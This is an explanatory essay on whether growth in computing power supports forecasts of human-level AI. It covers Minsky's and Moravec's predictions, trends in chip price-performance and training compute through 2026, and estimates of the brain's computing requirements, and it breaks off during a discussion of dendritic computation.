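# Whether faster computer chips support predictions that AI's hard problems will be solved within a generation

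## The argument from faster chips and the replies to it

Computers have grown exponentially faster and cheaper since the 1950s, and for about fifty years some researchers have used that growth to predict when artificial intelligence (AI) will match human ability. They estimate how much computing a human brain does, then extend the trend in computing power to find the year it will reach that amount. The hard problems are tasks that people do easily or with training but that programmers long found intractable: recognising objects, handling them, understanding language and solving unfamiliar problems. Critics commonly accept that computers are getting faster but deny that speed provides the ideas these tasks require, and some have added that nobody now alive will see AI succeed.

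The most quoted forecast in this debate comes from Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders. He wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". A generation of 25 to 30 years puts the date in the 1990s. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, quotes the sentence with the lines that lead up to it. In that passage, Minsky's evidence is a list of working programs that played games or learned to play them, handled abstract mathematical problems, or dealt with ordinary language. He does not mention the growth of computing power there. Shorter quotations, such as the one in the magazine American Heritage (2001), include the word "solved" but omit the milder claim about "few compartments".

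Minsky's prediction appears on the second page of *Computation* (1967), a textbook on the theory of what machines can calculate. In the preface, he told students that there was no reason to think machines had "limitations not shared by man". That claim is about what is possible in principle and doesn't depend on faster chips. Six years earlier, at a panel discussion that Muehlhauser quotes, Minsky had gone further. He thought it possible, though he doubted it, that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could equal human intelligence in fairly broad areas if it had a larger memory. Someone who believes that about an existing machine is waiting for programs rather than hardware. Whether Minsky's prediction came true is therefore weak evidence about the argument from faster chips, even though popular accounts have since linked the two. The trade site VKTR describes a guest on the PBS News Hour who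 reasoned that because computing power doubles every two years, Minsky's thinking machine may arrive within the lifetimes of today's college students.

### Moravec's case for raw power

Hans Moravec, who worked on computer vision at Stanford, compared the PDP-10, then the standard computer in AI laboratories, with the human nervous system in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (Moravec, 1976). By two rough calculations, he found the machine about a million times too weak. He thought engineers could close the gap in a decade, and that the gap explained why AI had disappointed. The shortage of computing power, he argued, was "creating problems where there are none, making others impossibly difficult". Researchers had to look for shortcuts that saved computation, "even where there is no evidence that they exist", when a crude method would work on a powerful enough machine.

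Moravec thought his colleagues failed to see this partly because they were worried about money. Admitting that the machines were hopelessly small might make AI look impractical and cost it funding. He also blamed "scientific snobbery". Influential people in the field, he said, wanted to find the laws of intelligence first, as theoretical physicists look for laws of nature, and assumed that building the machines would then be trivial. He asked where space travel would be if the rocket pioneers had begun by seeking universal laws of rocket construction.

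Moravec's main analogy was with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. Similarly, he argued, octopuses, birds and mammals evolved intelligence separately, so it cannot be all that hard to build. An aircraft whose engine is weak for its weight is extremely hard to get off the ground, and he cited Samuel Langley's steam-powered machine as an example, but with enough power even a shingle will fly. Builders can then improve a poor aeroplane by flying it, which teaches them more than trying to derive the best design from first principles. He thought computing power would do for AI what a powerful engine does for an aircraft. Researchers could run rival schemes that had been too slow to try and compare them by experiment, and the resulting better software would speed up the next round. The early systems would be clumsy, but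 he thought this was the faster way to reach elegant ones.

The part about birds and octopuses is hard to answer if one grants that a brain is a physical mechanism. The part about engines is weaker. Staying in the air is a single well-defined goal, and more thrust helps directly. Faster chips help a program recognise a cup or follow a conversation only if the programmer already has a method that would work at sufficient speed. Moravec asserts that brute-force solutions to most AI problems are known, and the argument depends heavily on this, but he names none in that passage.

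The record up to 1976 could not settle the matter. Moravec wrote that computers had improved tenfold every five years since the early days of AI, while the results had been "embarrassingly sparse". That is a ten-thousandfold improvement over two decades. A sceptic can take this as a sign that more computing power helps little, but Moravec thought the machines had started so far below the necessary level that even after this gain they needed to be a million times more powerful. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec 1978), a reworking of the essay, added an example that favoured him. In March 1977 a chess program won the Minnesota Open against strong human players on a computer about twenty times as fast as earlier chess machines. But in the same pages he called seeing, hearing and common sense the most disappointing areas of all, so any gains that speed had brought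 to chess had not yet extended to them.

The ten-year date also required assumptions beyond the price trend. Moravec estimated that $1,000 would buy a small computer somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10, and that a million of these would roughly equal a person. If prices kept falling tenfold every five years, $1,000 would buy that much computing power in thirty years, around 2006. To reach ten years, he assumed that a boom in microprocessors would cut prices a hundredfold in the first five years and tenfold in the next five, for a thousandfold drop overall, and he raised the budget a thousandfold, to $1 million. With the larger budget but the ordinary rate of price decline, the same millionfold gap would have closed in about 1991.

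For some years hardly anyone else published dated forecasts. The collection that Muehlhauser examined has only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three extrapolate the growth of computing power until it matches an estimate of the brain's. The collection is incomplete (Muehlhauser came across forecasts that were not in it), but it suggests that after the early optimism faded, people who still gave dates based them mainly on faster hardware.

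### The argument in four premises

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, though people often use the name loosely for any steady growth in computing power. Price-performance, the amount of computation one dollar buys, matters more to a forecaster because budgets limit what anyone can run. Older literature measures a computer's speed in MIPS, or million instructions per second. Current work on AI counts floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step, and writes operations per second as FLOP/s. The doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to double.

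Suppose that $1,000 buys 1 MIPS today, that price-performance doubles every two years, and that some task needs 1,000 MIPS. Ten doublings multiply the starting amount by 1,024, so in twenty years $1,000 will buy enough. In general,

wait = T × log₂(R / C)

where T is the doubling time, R the computing the task requires and C the computing the budget buys now. If the true requirement is ten times the estimate, the wait grows by 3.3 doublings, which is between six and seven years. Much of the argument's appeal comes from this. On an exponential curve a forecaster can be badly wrong about the brain and only moderately wrong about the date. The tolerance has limits, though, since an error of a factor of a thousand adds another twenty years.

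Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Computing per dollar keeps growing at a known rate.
2. The task needs a knowable amount of computing.
3. More computing yields better performance at the task.
4. Suitable programs arrive soon after the machines that can run them.

The argument's conclusion is a date. Premises 1 and 2 supply T and R, which determine the year when hardware will be adequate. Premise 3 makes that year relevant to the task. Premise 4 gets from that year to a date for AI by assuming that adequate programs will soon follow adequate machines. The formula does not include the lag between the two, and chip prices do not measure it.

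Those who deny premise 1 expect the trend to slow. The premise nonetheless has the best record of the argument's premises, and Muehlhauser (2016), in a separate study of AI timelines, uses the computation that a given sum will buy in twenty years as an example of something relatively easy to forecast. According to *Making AI Inevitable*, a history of such predictions by Fisher and Severini (2025), the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known user of the argument after Moravec, takes Moore's law as his template. He grants that any single technology levels off, but replies that a new one takes over each time and keeps the overall growth exponential. In their account, the philosopher Nick Bostrom is more cautious. He says the outcome depends on whether the trends continue and whether machines far beyond human intelligence are feasible at all, and he thinks both are likely but neither is guaranteed.

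Premise 2 fails if nobody can say how much computing the task takes. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, pointed out in 1961 that scientists did not know the brain's circuitry in detail or how its individual components worked. Moravec conceded some of this, and called the assumptions behind his own estimate "not unassailable".

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked premise 3. In a letter to *The New York Review of Books*, he argued that human understanding draws on the whole context of human life, and that it may be impossible to spell out this context in the explicit form a program needs. If he is right, running such a program on a faster computer only makes it fail sooner. His objection applies more strongly to programs whose knowledge people write in by hand than to machines that acquire their knowledge some other way. Experiments can test whether more computing power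 helps those machines.

Premise 4 has drawn the most objections from inside the field. Shannon wrote in 1963 that even with ten billion circuit elements, his figure for the neurons in a brain, engineers would not know how to connect them. John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI project, said in 1977 that the work awaited conceptual breakthroughs. Minsky himself came to a similar view. In 1984 *Fortune* reported that he and the AI researcher Roger Schank thought the fashionable commercial systems of the day mostly used twenty-year-old programming techniques, which cheaper computing had made practical, and that real advances would need new ideas. Their point partly supports premise 3, since cheaper machines had turned old methods into products. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, took the opposite view of premise 4. Fisher and Severini quote him in 1983 as saying that nobody could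 yet predict the technical route to superhuman machines, and that the route was "not important".

Fisher and Severini conclude that disputes over AI's future are philosophical disagreements about how technology changes over time, more than technical ones. That fits Vinge and Kurzweil well, but the four premises less well. Price records bear on the first premise, and tests of programs on faster machines bear on the third. Judgments of the second and fourth can depend more on temperament, because the brain estimates rest on little physiological evidence and nobody has a theory of how long ideas take to develop.

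### Three sceptical claims

People who reject the argument from faster chips may mean that machines will never solve AI's hard problems, that machines will not solve them in our lifetimes, or only that we cannot predict when from the improvement in hardware. These claims need different evidence, but people who have shown only the third often talk as if they had shown one of the others.

The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in 1961 that machines could never be intelligent. He relied on Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statements undecided. Muehlhauser replies that human brains are intelligent without violating the theorem, so it is unclear why a machine could not be. Dreyfus granted in his letter that a catalogue of AI's failures does not prove intelligent machines impossible, although he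 is often taken for a sceptic like Taube and did write that computers cannot be clever. Muehlhauser also finds that when Dreyfus called something impossible for a digital computer in his 1965 report on AI, he meant a computer programmed with the methods of that time.

"Not in our lifetimes" is also a forecast, as open to error as Moravec's. At the 1961 panel, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, asked Minsky, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Pierce said he did not know what would happen. Others were more willing to predict. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 42% put adult human-level intelligence in machines more than fifty years away, while 27% expected it within twenty. The survey apparently did not record how confident they were, so it shows only the range of their opinions.

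The third claim concerns evidence, and it is compatible with any date. McCarthy's own estimate was "five to 500 years".

Refuting the argument from faster chips does not show that AI's hard problems will take longer than a generation to solve. The conclusion may still be true, and errors in the premises could make the predicted date too late as well as too early. The brain may use far more computing than the task demands, in which case chips will be fast enough sooner than forecast. Someone may also find an efficient method that makes the programs possible before the forecast hardware arrives. If Minsky's guess about the IBM 704 had been correct, a good enough idea could have produced a broadly intelligent machine in the 1960s without better chips. Anyone who says the missing ideas will take a century needs to support that claim with estimates of how many are missing and how fast researchers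 find them.

The curve does not set an earliest date either, because Moravec estimated how much computing should be enough, and a cleverer program might need less. His thesis can still be tested over time. If a lack of computing power holds AI back, then machines with enough power should stop failing at vision and common sense once researchers have had some years to program them. If they still fail after that, a lack of computing power no longer explains the failure.

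## How fast computing has grown and what could slow it

The first premise is about computing per dollar, while Moore's law, strictly speaking, is about transistors. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, found that the number of components manufacturers could economically fit on one chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he lengthened the period to two years. For decades the choice of measure hardly mattered, because transistor counts, processor speeds and operations per dollar rose together. Since the mid-2000s they have risen at different rates.

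The total computing that researchers use also depends on how much they spend. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated that general computer power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS. Budgets had shrunk about as fast as computing got cheaper. According to *Power and Presence*, a book chapter by Moravec (1998), AI laboratories went from $10 million machines in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. In 1976, Moravec had contrasted AI's poor results with two decades of rapid improvement in computers, but in his later account most AI researchers never benefited from that improvement.

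### Moravec's curve and Kurzweil's law

Moravec collected figures for 150 calculating machines and computers built between 1900 and 1997 and plotted how many MIPS $1,000 would buy. The amount rose a thousandfold from 1900 to 1940, doubling about every four years, and a millionfold from 1940 to 1980, doubling every two years. He put the doubling time at 18 months in the 1980s and wrote that it seemed to have fallen to 12 months by the late 1990s. His line bent upwards on a logarithmic chart, where steady exponential growth would be a straight line. He concluded that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS, his estimate of what it takes to match a brain, before 2030.

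The 12-month figure rested on only the last few years of the series. The older figures were also uncertain. In 1976 Moravec estimated that computing improved tenfold every five years, which is a doubling time of 18 months, but in 1998 he gave a doubling time of two years for much of the same period. Over two decades, the faster rate produces about ten times as much improvement as the slower one.

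Ray Kurzweil's essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) offers a theory of the upward bend that makes two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that a new technology takes over whenever the old one stalls. Kurzweil described five in succession: electromechanical calculators, relay machines, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He saw Moore's law as only the latest stage in this series and expected three-dimensional molecular circuits to come next. The second claim is that doubling times keep getting shorter, because each generation of tools helps engineers build the next. By his estimates, they fell from three years before 1950 to one year around 2000.

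A mistake about the doubling time makes a forecast more wrong than a similar mistake about the brain's computing power, because if the doubling time is twice as long as the forecaster thinks, the whole wait is too. A personal computer in 1997 provided about 100 MIPS, a millionth of Moravec's target. The last column of the table gives the time needed to close a millionfold gap.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over 25 years | Wait for a millionfold gain |
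|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 100% | about 34 million | 20 years |
| 18 months | 59% | about 100,000 | 30 years |
| 24 months | 41% | about 5,800 | 40 years |
| 30 months | 32% | about 1,000 | 50 years |

Counted from 1997, these waits end in about 2017, 2027, 2037 and 2047. Doubling every 18 months, rather than every 12, would therefore have been fast enough to meet Moravec's date of "before 2030". At the two-year rate he gave for the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s, the wait would have ended about seven years too late.

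### The end of Dennard scaling

Single-processor speed began growing more slowly in the mid-2000s, when Dennard scaling ended. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM had worked out in 1974 how to shrink a transistor without overheating the chip. The power a transistor draws in switching is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance, V the voltage and f the number of times it switches per second. If engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its former length, twice as many transistors fit in the same area. Capacitance falls to 0.7 of its old value, the voltage can be lowered by the same factor, and each transistor can switch about 1.4 times as fast. Power per transistor becomes 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or roughly half, so the chip has twice as many transistors, each of them faster, but uses the same amount of power and runs no hotter.

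The scheme works only if the voltage falls with every generation. By the mid-2000s it could not fall much further, because transistors designed for very low voltages leak current even when switched off. With the voltage fixed, the same calculation gives 0.7 × 1 × 1.4, or about 1, so each smaller transistor draws about as much power as the old one, and twice as many draw twice as much. Designers therefore largely gave up on raising clock speeds and used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip.

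More cores help only when the work can be divided. If a tenth of a program's running time is spent on steps that must run one after another, no number of cores will make it more than ten times faster. Most of the work in a neural network can be divided, because it is multiplying large tables of numbers, and thousands of those multiplications can run at once. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers had developed to draw images for games, happened to suit this work very well.

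In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology fitted exponential trends to the datacentre GPUs that Nvidia, the dominant maker, released from 2007 to 2025. Speed in 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years. For the fastest chip of each year, this speed grew by 69% a year, slightly less than the growth rate for Intel's desktop processors in the late 1990s, when Dennard scaling was fully in effect. But launch prices of the fastest chips also rose by 23% a year, and their rated power rose from 171 watts to 1,100.

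The shift to GPUs only partly counts as one of Kurzweil's takeovers, because GPUs use the same silicon transistors as the processors whose work they took over. Moravec had expected devices based on quantum interference to start entering chips within about ten years, but nothing of the kind has replaced the ordinary transistor. Growth continued through specialisation instead, which can provide only a limited gain. Moravec estimated that a universal machine may use ten or more times the resources of one built for a single task, and designers can make that saving only once.

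Another part of the improvement came from less precise arithmetic. A 16-bit number takes half the memory of a 32-bit number, and circuits that handle it are smaller and faster. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that hardware for 16-bit numbers, and then for multiplying tables of them, raised 16-bit performance roughly tenfold from 2016 onwards. Nvidia's latest chips can work with 4-bit numbers, so there is little room to reduce precision further. Some popular accounts of GPU progress compare the speed of old chips at 16 bits with that of new chips at 4 bits, which gives nearly double the rate of improvement the researchers found. The 64-bit performance that many scientific simulations need peaked with a 2022 chip and has since declined.

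### What a dollar buys

The best recent figure for performance per dollar comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI and its hardware. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, it divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. It weighted each operation by the number of bits involved, so that a switch to less precise arithmetic would not by itself count as progress. Performance per dollar grew by 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years.

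The series covers only twelve quarters, and growth was uneven. It ran at 6% a year until mid-2024, then at roughly 100% a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. The 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66% a year, which compounds over 25 years to a gain of between 2,000-fold and 300,000-fold. However, a longer comparison by Epoch AI supports the central figure. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance. That is a 37-fold gain per dollar in nine years, which also gives a doubling time of 1.7 years.

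Del Sozzo and colleagues found somewhat slower growth in computing per dollar over their longer period, using prices not adjusted for inflation. An earlier Epoch AI study, which covered all kinds of GPUs, found even slower growth.

| What a dollar buys | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold 2023–2025, weighted by bits (Epoch AI) | 49% | 1.7 years |
| Nvidia datacentre GPUs 2007–2025, 16-bit (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 41% | 2.0 years |
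| The same GPUs, 32-bit | 31% | 2.5 years |
| GPUs of all kinds, earlier study (Epoch AI) | 32% | 2.5 years |
| Nvidia datacentre GPUs, memory bandwidth | 8% | about 9 years |

None of these doubling times is close to 12 months. The comparison is rough, because Moravec used the price of whole computers and their speed on general programs, whereas the modern studies use the price of AI chips and their theoretical peak speed. It favours the newer machines, because ordinary programs have gained less from GPUs than AI has. Growth has continued, as Kurzweil predicted, but it has stopped accelerating. If doubling times had kept shrinking, they would now be well under a year.

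Purchase price is also only part of the cost. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes that series like its own leave out electricity, cooling and buildings. And a chip reaches its peak speed only if memory can deliver data fast enough. Moravec wrote in 1998 that the ratio of memory to speed had stayed constant throughout the history of computing, at about one byte for each instruction per second. On Nvidia's chips, memory has fallen behind speed, with its size and bandwidth doubling only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Processors then sit idle waiting for data, a problem engineers call the memory wall. For a program limited purely by bandwidth, performance per dollar would grow 8% a year, or six- to sevenfold over 25 years instead of several thousandfold.

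That is the worst case, and the newest hardware has done better. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its findings to December 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. The index used for the larger figure accounts for memory and communication between chips.

### The price rises of 2026

Epoch AI's price series stops at the end of 2025, just before computing became more expensive. AI chips need large amounts of fast memory, and three companies make most of the world's supply. *How AI boom is exhausting memory supply, sending RAM prices soaring* (Sharma, 2026) explains that these companies cannot simply switch production over, because each bit of the high-bandwidth memory that surrounds an AI chip uses up the capacity to make about three bits of ordinary memory. According to market figures in TechRadar's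 *Memory price skyrockets*, revenue from DRAM, the standard type of working memory, was 369% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while shipments were only about 4% larger. The average price was therefore about four and a half times as high as a year earlier.

Ford and King (2026) report in *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%*, citing unnamed sources, that servers with Nvidia's chips will in many cases cost over 15% more from early 2027.

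Estimates of how much chip rental prices have risen vary widely. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, put the rise since January at 120% for Nvidia's B200 and 35% for the older H100, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. A different index, which the Russian technology site iXBT reported in August in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), shows the B200 rising from just under $5 an hour to between $5.50 and $5.80, an increase of less than 20%. Nebius, a cloud company, raised its list prices for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Prices are clearly rising, and more expensive memory cannot be the whole cause, because the six-year-old A100 also costs more to rent than it did in January, and its owners paid for its memory long ago. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*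 attributes a 40% rise in H100 rental prices by the spring to a surge in demand for AI services.

None of this matters much to a forecast that spans a generation unless it lasts. With a doubling time of 1.7 years, a 15% price rise delays progress by about four months, and a doubling of prices delays it by 1.7 years. Nvidia keeps 75% of its sales revenue after production costs, so competition could in principle also cut prices by up to a factor of four without any improvement in the chips. Like specialisation, that would be a one-time gain and would not change the long-run rate.

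### Cheaper chips, more money and longer runs

The computing that goes into AI models has grown much faster than chips have improved. Training compute, the total number of operations used to produce a model, has risen 4.4-fold a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI, and most of the growth came from increased spending. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mainly at Google DeepMind, attributes growth of about 1.5x a year to better hardware and about 2.5x to investment. Multiplied together, these give 3.75x a year, close to the fourfold growth it reports for the largest training runs. Over ten years, the hardware gains compound to about 58-fold and the investment growth to about 9,500-fold.

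Epoch AI has split the growth differently, using models from 2018 onwards. Each year, individual chips became 1.41 times as fast, developers used 1.69 times as many of them, and training runs lasted 1.53 times as long. The product is 3.6, a little below the 4.2 that Epoch AI measures directly, because its data on some models are incomplete. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for only about a quarter of the growth. Cheaper computing probably accounts for even less, because the faster chips also cost more.

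Moore's law properly refers only to the hardware part. When a new generation of chips doubles the computing a dollar buys, everyone benefits and nobody has to pay for the gain again. A larger budget lasts only as long as investors or customers provide it. Between 1960 and 1990, AI researchers' budgets shrank enough to cancel out the gains from better hardware. Since 2010, growing budgets have multiplied the gains from hardware.

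Moravec did not foresee that companies would spend billions of dollars on computing for AI. By 1998 the largest supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of his estimate of the brain's computing power, but he thought nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He therefore expected AI to wait until the hardware was cheap. Because companies may buy the hardware before then, a forecast based on price alone can predict AI too late.

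But spending will reach its limit much sooner than chips will. Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, and its computing bill has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the bill would rise from about $40 billion a year to $2.6 trillion in three years, roughly 8% of current US GDP. Spending cannot keep outgrowing the economy for 25 years. Once it grows only as fast as the economy, growth in training compute will fall back towards the rate of hardware improvement. By Genewein and colleagues' figures, training compute would then grow about 58-fold over a decade instead of 550,000-fold. How much this would slow the models' improvement also depends on how fast methods improve.

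The length of training runs is also limited, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. Epoch AI estimates that beyond about nine months, a developer would do better to wait and start later. It expects leading developers to reach that length around 2027, give or take two years. They could compensate by using more chips, which again means spending more.

### Physical and economic limits

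Even the hardware rate depends on transistors shrinking and chips growing, which may not continue. The thinnest parts of a modern transistor are some tens of atoms across, so designers can halve them only a few more times. Del Sozzo and colleagues also note that Nvidia's chips had grown close to the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Since 2024 the company has built its leading products from several chips joined together. That raises performance per product, but part of the gain comes from using more silicon.

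In the mid-1990s commentators worried about chip factories costing a billion dollars, and the most advanced ones now cost tens of billions. Moravec answered that costs were high because large companies were competing fiercely, which drove prices down for users, and that cheaper plants could make the same circuits in smaller numbers. His answer looks weaker today because a single company in Taiwan makes almost all of the specialised chips that AI depends on, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

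Keeping up the pace also takes more and more research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb calculated that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Moore's law looked steady because the industry increased its research effort by about 7% a year. If that effort stopped growing, each doubling would take longer even without a physical barrier. AI systems might take over some of the work. Genewein and colleagues mention one that has already improved circuits for production chips, though a few such cases don't show much about the overall rate of progress.

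Electricity limits how much computing can be built more than it limits gains in performance per dollar. According to Epoch AI, the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew about 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, while their hardware costs and power needs doubled each year, so most of the gain came from spending more on larger machines. Epoch AI similarly finds that OpenAI's datacentre power tripled in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing grew about fourfold a year. A one-gigawatt site that doubled every year would need about 1,000 gigawatts after ten years, roughly twice the average electrical output of the United States. Electricity is less of a threat to performance per dollar because chips are also becoming more efficient, and for Nvidia's GPUs performance per watt has grown faster than performance per dollar.

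Moravec answered such lists by pointing out that people had predicted the end of progress in chips before. In the mid-1970s chips held about ten thousand components, with details barely larger than the wavelength of the light that printed them. Experienced engineers warned of overheating, stray radiation and random variation between transistors, but progress then sped up. Moravec wrote that the solutions had been in research laboratories for years while the engineers who wrote the warnings were busy perfecting established processes. In 1996 a new round of articles predicted that progress would continue for perhaps another decade. He expected them to be just as wrong, because "where there is sufficient financial incentive, there is a way."

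The articles of 1996 were half right. They listed heat and leaking current among the dangers, and these ended Dennard scaling about ten years later. Computing kept growing because transistor counts kept rising and GPUs made use of them, but the obstacle changed which programs benefited and how much money and power buyers needed. Moravec's history is a good reason to distrust anyone who names the year progress will stop, but it gives much less support to a particular rate of growth. Over 25 years, the 12-month doubling time he saw in 1998 implies about 5,800 times as much computing per dollar as a two-year doubling time.

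## How much computing a human brain's work requires

To turn a growth rate into a date, a forecaster needs a target. The usual target is brain-equivalent computing, the number of operations per second that would be enough to do what a human brain does. Nobody can measure this number directly, because brains don't execute instructions and neuroscientists disagree about which of the brain's physical processes matter to thought. Forecasters therefore start with something they can measure, such as the number of connections between nerve cells or the work done by a small, well-studied piece of tissue, and scale up.

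### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec's 1998 estimate starts with the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understand it unusually well, and robot-vision programs already did a similar job. The retina has about 100 million neurons and sends its results to the brain through a nerve of about a million fibres. Each fibre reports on one small patch of the image, signalling an edge or a movement there. The calculation has four steps:

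1. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement.
2. A million detections, one for each fibre, therefore take 100 million instructions.
3. The retina seems to process about ten images a second, so matching it takes 1,000 million instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

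Moravec's estimate allows each of the brain's 100 billion neurons 1,000 instructions a second. He conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can send up to 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. He had in mind very efficient programs that reproduce what a group of a thousand neurons does together, without copying the individual cells.

In 1976, Moravec used similar reasoning to estimate how much computing human vision requires. He assumed that the visual cortex is a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, such as picking out sharp detail, on a million-point image. The visual system would then perform 1,000 such operations on each image, or 10,000 a second at ten images a second. A PDP-10 computer needed at least ten seconds to perform one operation on a picture of 256 by 256 points, or about 160 seconds for a million points.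 Matching human vision would therefore take about 1.6 million PDP-10s. Moravec reduced this to about 100,000 because a general-purpose computer does not have to apply every operation to every part of every picture.

In a separate calculation in the same essay, Moravec used information theory to compare the whole nervous system with a computer. He counted how many different states each could reach per second. Forty billion neurons that can each switch on or off every millisecond give 40 trillion bits a second, against at most 27 million for a PDP-10. His claim that computers were a million times too weak comes from this comparison.

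The elementary step takes nearly the same amount of computing in both essays. At one instruction per microsecond, the speed Moravec assumed for the PDP-10, the 1976 figure is about 150 instructions per image point, compared with 100 in 1998. The totals differ much more, since the 1976 figure of a million PDP-10s is about 10¹² instructions a second, a hundredth of the 1998 estimate. Between the two essays, Moravec used 10¹³, in a passage that the AI researcher Paul Christiano quotes in the discussion of Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). Moravec's estimate thus rose tenfold twice in 22 years, mostly because he changed how he scaled up from a small piece of tissue.

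### Whether the retina is a fair sample

Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a review he wrote for Open Philanthropy. He gives estimates of this type less weight than other types, partly because the retina may differ too much from the rest of the brain and because nobody knows how much computing it takes to reproduce everything the retina does. Some recent neural-network models of retinal cells point to much higher requirements. Moravec could match a program to the retina because he had a fair idea of what it does, but neuroscientists don't know what most circuits deeper in the brain do.

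Scaling by volume is also questionable. By Moravec's figures, the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neurons would have given him 10¹² instructions a second, a hundredth of his estimate. Volume is the better guide if most of the computing happens at the connections between neurons, which fill much of the space, but Moravec did not show that most of it happens there. The volume ratio is also rough. He said only that the retina is smaller than a sheet one centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which has one 30,000th the volume of a 1,500-cubic-centimetre brain.

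Moravec found support for his estimate in chess. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed chess moves at a speed equivalent to 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could use his brainpower with an efficiency of one thirtieth on a problem as strange as chess. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and Moravec got it by dividing Deep Blue's speed by the estimate he was checking. If the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, the efficiency becomes one part in 3,000, which is no less believable for an organ that evolved to do other things. The chess result counts somewhat against very low estimates. If Kasparov's brain performed only 10¹² instructions a second, he nearly matched a machine with three times its total computing power, though a much better method of choosing moves could explain even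 that result.

Memory provides another weak check. Moravec assumed that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons, stores one byte. That makes 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte per MIPS, the same ratio as in the computers of his day. But one byte was a guess, and the ratio in computers reflected what buyers wanted.

### Counting spikes and simulating cells

Carlsmith puts more trust in estimates based on the brain's own mechanisms. Neurons communicate by brief electrical pulses called spikes, which pass from one cell to the next at synapses. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. If a spike crosses each synapse about once a second, and computing its effect takes between 1 and 100 FLOP, including any learning at the synapse, the total is between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith's range is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, with the lower end allowing for neurons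 that fire less often. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed.

The choice of what to count can change the estimate greatly. If a program must update every synapse once a millisecond, instead of only when a spike arrives, even one FLOP per update brings the total to between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a similar range, 9 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸, by assuming that every neuron fires at its maximum rate of 1,000 to 2,000 spikes a second, although real neurons fire far less often on average.

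Dendrites, the branching fibres through which a neuron receives its inputs, are probably the largest source of doubt about how much computing it takes to work out whether a single neuron fires. In a simple model, the neuron adds up 1,000 inputs, and the whole calculation takes about 1,010 FLOP. Letting ten dendritic branches each do a small calculation first raises the total only to 1,120. But in a 2020 study that Carlsmith discusses, Beniaguev and colleagues needed a seven-layer artificial neural network to predict the behaviour of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. Carlsmith calculates that running such a network for each of 100 billion neurons would take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. When the researchers removed the effects of one type of receptor from the simulated cell, a far smaller network was enough.

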